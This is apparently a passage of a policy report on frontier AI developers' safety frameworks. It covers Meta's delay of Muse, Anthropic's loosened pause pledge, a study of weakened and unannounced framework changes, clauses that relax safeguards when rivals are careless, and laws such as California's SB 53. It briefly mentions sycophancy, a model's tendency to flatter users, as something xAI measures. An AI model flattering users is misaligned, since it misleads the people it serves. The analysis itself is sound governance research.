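### Why Meta delayed Muse

On 15 September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had delayed Muse for several months to focus on safety and security. Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision* reports an interview in which he was discussing a consumer agent. Muse can connect to a person's email, calendar and health records, and to payment services such as PayPal. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) instead describes Muse as an advanced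 AI model, which makes the delay sound like a response to dangerous capabilities.

Zuckerberg said in the interview that Meta already had a good version a few months earlier and wanted to get privacy and security right. He also said he had held it back to make it "a better product for people". These are sensible reasons to delay an agent that can read someone's email and spend their money, but safety frameworks mainly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. He mentioned no evaluation result or threshold, and Meta had not announced a launch date that outsiders could compare with the actual one.

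His explanation of the delay does not depend on a framework. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), a report in Telugu, reproduces his post in English, in which he argued that customers will reject agents that don't do what they ask and that companies face heavy liability for harm. He described the delay as part of Meta's everyday work. If he is right, Meta would have delayed Muse without a framework, and so might any company selling a similar product.

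Zuckerberg also had a reason to present the delay this way. Three days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the industry to coordinate a slower pace, and Zuckerberg was arguing that each company could act alone. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. The delay was probably real, since he described it in both the post and the interview, but his statements are the only evidence for its length and cause.

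### Anthropic's weaker pledge

Anthropic, by contrast, loosened a framework it already had. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it committed to pause training more powerful models or delay their release whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. Zhu found that Anthropic had softened this commitment by October 2024. If it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could instead take interim measures approved by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

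The version in force in 2025 still committed Anthropic to monitoring a model's abilities during pre-training and, if they reached the level that called for stricter security, pausing training until that security was in place. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed this commitment and another to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Anthropic now promises to delay development only under conditions that include having a significant lead over its competitors.

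In its announcement, Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. It wanted commitments that one company could realistically keep on its own, and it separated these from the measures it thought the whole industry should take. This is a fair argument against keeping a promise that the company expected to break. But Anthropic also withdrew the strictest part of the pledge before outsiders could see whether it would honour it.

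The earlier versions of Anthropic's policy affected at least one launch, leading the company to add stronger biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could do that without stopping work, so the episode is weaker evidence that the policy would have led to a pause.

Launches after February 2026 do not show a general loss of caution. Anthropic still required strong biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4.7, and had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic also experimented with reducing the model's cyber skills during training, which its framework did not require. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, which its framework also did not require. In November, Amodei announced a delay to the next training run, although no incident had prompted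 it.

Testing declined in one respect. Anthropic ran human uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released shortly before the revision, but reported none for Opus 4.7. The weaker policy may have made this easier. Anthropic may also have seen less need for a trial because Opus 4.7 did worse than Mythos Preview on two tests related to novel biological weapons.

Anthropic's models became much more capable around the time its policy changed. Staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect. A company that gains a model able to attack major operating systems might restrict access more tightly under either policy. Such restrictions would hide any loosening that the new policy caused, and difference-in-differences would correct for them only if the comparison company's models had improved by a similar amount in the same months.

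OpenAI is the obvious developer to compare with Anthropic because it kept its main framework throughout. On the institute's index, Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.02 less than OpenAI's, effectively no difference. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, while OpenAI's stayed at C+. Yet one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to reverse it. The reviewers also credited the policy with detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews, and this thoroughness probably raised the grade by more than the policy's being less binding lowered it.

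### How frameworks change over time

The three cases are part of a wider pattern that Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured in September 2026. He collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one. He traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or appeared for the first time. He counted a change of wording only if it altered something such as who must act, when, or how firmly.

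Among existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. The share falls to a little under half if the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes. Both figures give every commitment equal weight, although a promise to pause training matters far more than a promise to review a document every six months.

Zhu then compared the changes with what each company had told the public about its revision. Companies had not clearly announced 64% of the changes. In 30% of cases the companies did not mention the change at all, and in the rest they named a general topic without saying what had changed or in which direction. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels, but in one of them it had replaced a doubling of the pace of AI progress with a "substantial" acceleration, which is harder to test.

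| Revision | Weaker, removed or moved | Stronger | New | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account published |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account published |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |

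xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, the fourth being a change to a single commitment in the February 2025 draft. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not do so for version 3.0, its largest recent revision. It wrote at length about the pause pledge, yet it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of worrying capabilities that needed investigation.

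Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. They left out both kinds entirely at similar rates, 33% and 30% respectively. They seem to describe unwelcome changes more vaguely, perhaps to look good or because they write about a revision's overall purpose instead of its details. Zhu makes no claim about intent.

Anthropic's language model, Claude, made the first pass at coding all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them, spot-checked the rest, and re-examined 249 after repeat runs disagreed with the coding. No other person coded them independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50, they largely agreed with Zhu on whether commitments had become weaker, but much less on whether companies had announced the changes clearly. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64%. Claude might also have favoured its own maker,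 but there is no obvious sign of this, since in the final coding Anthropic's revision is one of the most one-sided in the study.

Zhu also compared framework revisions from before and after the start of 2026. California's law requires large developers to justify any material change to their frameworks, but the share of changes not clearly announced rose from 60% to 67%. He had no comparison group and only a few revisions from each period, so he did not conclude that the law had failed.

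The revisions make it hard for researchers studying releases to tell when a policy started and stopped. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, so two models launched a few months apart might have faced different rules. On 8 June, the day before it released Claude Fable 5, the company also changed the thresholds for automated AI research and novel chemical or biological weapons in a companion document written largely to meet California's law. Anthropic may have been updating its paperwork before the launch, but Zhu could not check whether the new thresholds were harder or easier to cross, because the company had withdrawn the document's earlier versions by the time he looked for them.

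## Do the two groups influence each other?

Developers with and without safety frameworks influence each other, so neither group shows how the other would behave if frameworks did not exist. OpenAI and Google have written that a rival's weakly protected model may affect how strictly they protect their own. In the other direction, xAI has borrowed a test from Anthropic, and California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026. There is little evidence that a company has relaxed its safeguards because of a rival, but some could do so without telling anyone.

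A comparison group has to be unaffected by the policy under study. If most people in a town get a flu vaccine, their unvaccinated neighbours also catch flu less often, so comparing the two groups understates the vaccine's effect. Similarly, if developers without safety frameworks copied the practices of those with them, the comparison would understate the frameworks' effect. Frameworks would also look weak if the companies that have them lowered their standards to match their rivals, but in that case the comparison would be correct because the frameworks would be failing to hold standards up.

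### Clauses that depend on rivals

A competitor-contingent clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals release comparable models without them. The most explicit one is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). It applies if another leading developer builds or releases a model with "high" or "critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that danger, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival had done. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

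A less conspicuous provision may matter more. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and what the public knows about their safeguards. The provision does not require OpenAI to announce this or to keep stronger safeguards than its rivals. A careless release by another developer could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the more conspicuous clause.

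Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar provision for models that have reached a danger level for misuse. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, Google wrote, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage does not commit Google to announcing such a judgement or to staying stricter than its rivals. Google may also judge its protection against theft of the weights adequate if similar models are protected equally well. Taken literally, that could be a very low standard, because some developers publish their weights and so do not protect them from theft at all.

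Google does not apply the argument to every danger. For models that could speed up AI research, its examples of what to weigh before release include the model's own tendencies, but not what rivals offer. This makes sense, because another company's badly behaved model does not make Google's any safer.

Meta's current rules are less direct. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta picks and tests a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies' models, and uses the results when it assesses its own. The rules for approving a launch don't list a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to relax. Meta's 2025 framework, however, made its strictest commitment depend on a comparison with other models. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Meta would stop development only if it could not reduce the danger and the model would "uniquely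 enable" a catastrophe. The commitment would therefore not apply if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible.

In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta wrote that it would "stop development" of a model at the critical level if it could not mitigate the risk. In version 2, Meta also dropped those words from the sentence, which now only refers readers to a table of measures.

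OpenAI's clause depends on a rival being careless. Anthropic's weakened pledge to delay development applies only if Anthropic has a significant lead, among other conditions, so a close competitor could free it from the pledge even if that competitor had excellent safeguards.

### Have companies used them?

OpenAI is not known to have announced that it has used its clause, although rivals may have met the trigger. Alibaba's and Z.ai's models, which answered almost every hazardous virology question, are the most likely to have done so, but OpenAI would still have had to confirm that they had reached "high" in biology.

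OpenAI's known changes in 2026 went the other way. In November, OpenAI described two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to use by staff and one before public release. The clause may not last, since Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

The other companies are harder to check. Google did not need its provision for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell below its capability thresholds, but it could have relied on the provision for a later model without saying so. Meta rated Muse Spark "high" before mitigation and reported adding safeguards, which suggests that it did not simply point to its rivals. Anthropic delayed a training run in November even though its competitors were close, so it seems to have done more than its policy required.

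The best-known examples of this reasoning did not involve these clauses. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with Chinese open-weight models, although the company had rated gpt-oss below "high" and so needed no exemption. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic cited a Moonshot model, among others, to argue that a gap in its safeguards mattered little.

### The marginal-risk argument

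Let $S$ be the set of models that people can already use and $H(S)$ the harm we should expect from them. A company that releases a new model $m$ adds

$$H(S\cup\{m\})-H(S)$$

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists without it. If anyone can download a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus, a second model that gives the same explanation adds little harm. Strict filters on the second model would then do little to stop attackers but would still inconvenience legitimate virologists. xAI used a simple form of this argument in its December 2025 framework, which allowed its models to answer some dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find, for example through an internet search.

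The argument works only if the existing model is a real substitute. An open-weight model that is several months behind may fail at the step where an attacker most needs help. Running it may also take expensive hardware and some technical skill, while using a chatbot takes only an account. No developer without a framework seems to have had a model as good at cyberattacks as GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI could not use this argument to justify releasing Astra's full cyber functions.

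A more serious objection is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose four companies loosen their filters one after another, and each step raises the expected harm by 3%, which the company considers too small to matter. Together the four steps raise it by about 12.6%, because $1.03^4\approx1.126$. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would not prevent this. If the rival's filters stop 5% of harmful requests, a company whose filters stopped 95% could drop to 10% and still keep that promise.

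Open weights make the problem harder to reverse, because each release permanently raises the level of risk that the next company compares its model to.

OpenAI's conditions provide some protection. A company that must announce a relaxation will face criticism for it, and a flexible rule that a company follows may be better than an absolute one that it quietly breaks. But the condition on overall risk depends on OpenAI's own judgement, and the separate provision on baseline risk requires no announcement.

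One way to limit the problem is to measure a model's danger against a fixed baseline year. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, OpenAI assesses whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 can't make OpenAI's model look less dangerous by that standard. However, this baseline determines only how OpenAI rates the model's ability, and the company could still take rivals into account under the *Preparedness Framework* when it decides which safeguards are sufficient.

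Another way is for everyone to accept the same rules. Google acknowledges in its framework that some mitigations protect society only if all relevant companies adopt them. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).

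By then, OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a shared safety framework. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed this in September without giving details. Lawyers warned that such coordination might break American competition law, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argued that it could let the leaders write rules that protect their lead. If the three companies agree on their safeguards, their launches are also no longer independent observations of what a framework does.

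### What xAI borrowed

xAI's documents contain the best evidence of influence in the other direction. In its December 2025 framework, xAI wrote that it measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users, with a test that Anthropic introduced. It referred to red-teaming methods from the Frontier Model Forum, and it developed its restricted biology questions with SecureBio, which also reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. xAI also used public benchmarks. One of them, BioLP-bench, inserts a mistake into a laboratory protocol and asks the model to find it. Outside groups had already done much of the work of designing tests, so it was cheaper for xAI to start testing.

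A developer can borrow a benchmark without adopting the safety rule that goes with it. xAI listed Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as a way to measure a dangerous ability, so it treated a high score as a warning. Mistral used the same benchmark to promote Large 4.

Criticism of the Grok 4 launch may also have influenced xAI, but the only evidence is the timing. xAI had promised the finished policy months earlier, so the criticism can't be the whole reason for it. The criticism more plausibly led xAI to publish the model card, which came late.

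### China and Mistral

Frameworks have spread beyond the United States, but apparently not to China. METR lists 12 developers with published policies, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, but none from China. METR also offers a model policy, the *Safety and Security Framework*, which is available in Chinese and which any company may copy freely. Chinese developers could easily adopt it, but there is no public sign that any has.

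Some Chinese testing, such as Moonshot's automated attacks on Kimi K2 and Z.ai's use of a cyber benchmark, resembles Western practice. The Future of Life Institute's index may also have had some influence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions. But he was praising his own project, and Z.ai was the only developer without a framework that had answered the index's survey. There is better evidence that China's proposed export ban led Chinese companies to cut their models' cyber skills in late 2026.

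Mistral has openly rejected part of the approach, telling Axios that the index penalises open-source developers and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Yet it staged the release of Large 4 around security tests, much as a company with a framework might.

| Possible influence | What is documented | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Other organisations' tests on xAI | xAI used a test from Anthropic and biology questions developed with SecureBio | That rivals' frameworks influenced the limits xAI chose |
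| Criticism of Grok 4 on xAI | xAI published its policy and the card the next month | That the criticism caused either |
| Western norms on Chinese developers | Some similar tests, one survey response, a policy template in Chinese | That any Chinese developer tested more because of them |
| American restrictions on Mistral | Mistral advertises cyber work that rivals' models refuse | That Mistral would have been stricter if its rivals had been less strict |

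### Laws that require publication

Laws now do some of what voluntary frameworks did, and they apply to both groups. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, shaped xAI's December 2025 framework.

The act's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 100 trillion trillion arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. As Zhu explains, they must publish a framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. The framework must address catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

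The act therefore now requires large American developers to publish a framework if they train models of that size. A study of launches since January 2026 can't include an American company comparable to OpenAI that has no framework, unless that company is breaking the law. It can only compare strong frameworks with weak ones, which differ because the act lets companies choose their own thresholds.

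The EU's rules are broader, but they produce less public information. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based, and imposes extra duties on models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10 trillion trillion operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

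Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Zhu reports that signatories must keep a safety and security framework, review it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The office sees the full document, but the public may see only a summary. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as such a summary. A company that appears to have no framework might therefore have one that only the regulator has read. Among the developers discussed here, Mistral is the most likely example because it is based in the EU.

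New York's act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add audits from 2028. Both target large developers, so they will mostly affect companies that already publish a framework. Two proposals in Congress would go beyond requiring publication. According to InfoCom, the FRONTIER Act would make laboratories submit new models to independent evaluators, and a bill still under negotiation would let the commerce secretary have models tested before release.

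Chinese developers remain the largest group with no clear duty to publish. Their own government requires a security assessment, but companies submit it to regulators rather than publish it. DeepSeek may fall outside the foreign laws' main duties because it uses less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 used computing power equal to about 4% of California's threshold and 42% of the EU's, though the later V4 Pro may have used more. Alibaba earns far more than $500 million a year, but it is uncertain whether its models are large enough to be covered, and California might struggle to enforce its law against a company in China. Smaller developers elsewhere can also stay below the limits.

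### Which way the bias runs

Suppose that all developers would wait 30 days before a release if frameworks did not exist. Let $e$ be the number of days that a framework adds to its own developer's wait, $r$ the days that developers with frameworks take back because of lax rivals, and $s$ the days that other developers add by copying them. The observed gap is then

$$(30+e-r)-(30+s)=(e-r)-s$$

The true effect on developers with frameworks is $e-r$. Copying makes the gap smaller than this effect, but relaxation reduces the effect itself.

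| Invented case | Wait with a framework | Wait without one | Observed gap | True effect on developers with frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 45 days | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Others copy the frameworks | 45 days | 36 days | 9 days | 15 days |
| Developers with frameworks relax | 39 days | 30 days | 9 days | 9 days |
| Others become less careful | 45 days | 24 days | 21 days | 15 days |

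The gap between the two groups is nine days whether developers without frameworks copy those with them or developers with frameworks relax. In the first case the frameworks have slowed the whole industry, while in the second competition has undone 40% of their effect.

A search for copying could miss the possibility in the last row. If Anthropic and OpenAI refuse cyber work, a rival can win customers by accepting it, as Mistral tries to do. The refusals may then lead other companies to offer more dangerous functions than they otherwise would. In that case, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate how much frameworks restrain the companies that have them.

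A law that slows only the companies without frameworks, as China's security assessment may do, has the same effect on the gap as copying. A law that applies to everyone does reduce what voluntary policies add, because the companies with frameworks would have had to obey it anyway. However, California now requires the kind of document that several companies had already written voluntarily. If their example helped bring about the law, part of the law's effect is also due to frameworks, and no comparison of companies after 2026 would detect it.

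Tracking each group over time would help to distinguish copying from relaxation, since copying changes the companies without frameworks and relaxation changes those with them. Both kinds of change have happened. xAI became quicker to publish model cards and OpenAI reportedly shortened its safety testing, but influence between the groups is only one possible cause of each.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, so only earlier launches are certain to be free of any framework's influence. GPT-4 was one of them, but it was much less capable than the models of 2026 and had few serious rivals, so its seven-month wait before release is a poor guide to what OpenAI would do today without a framework.
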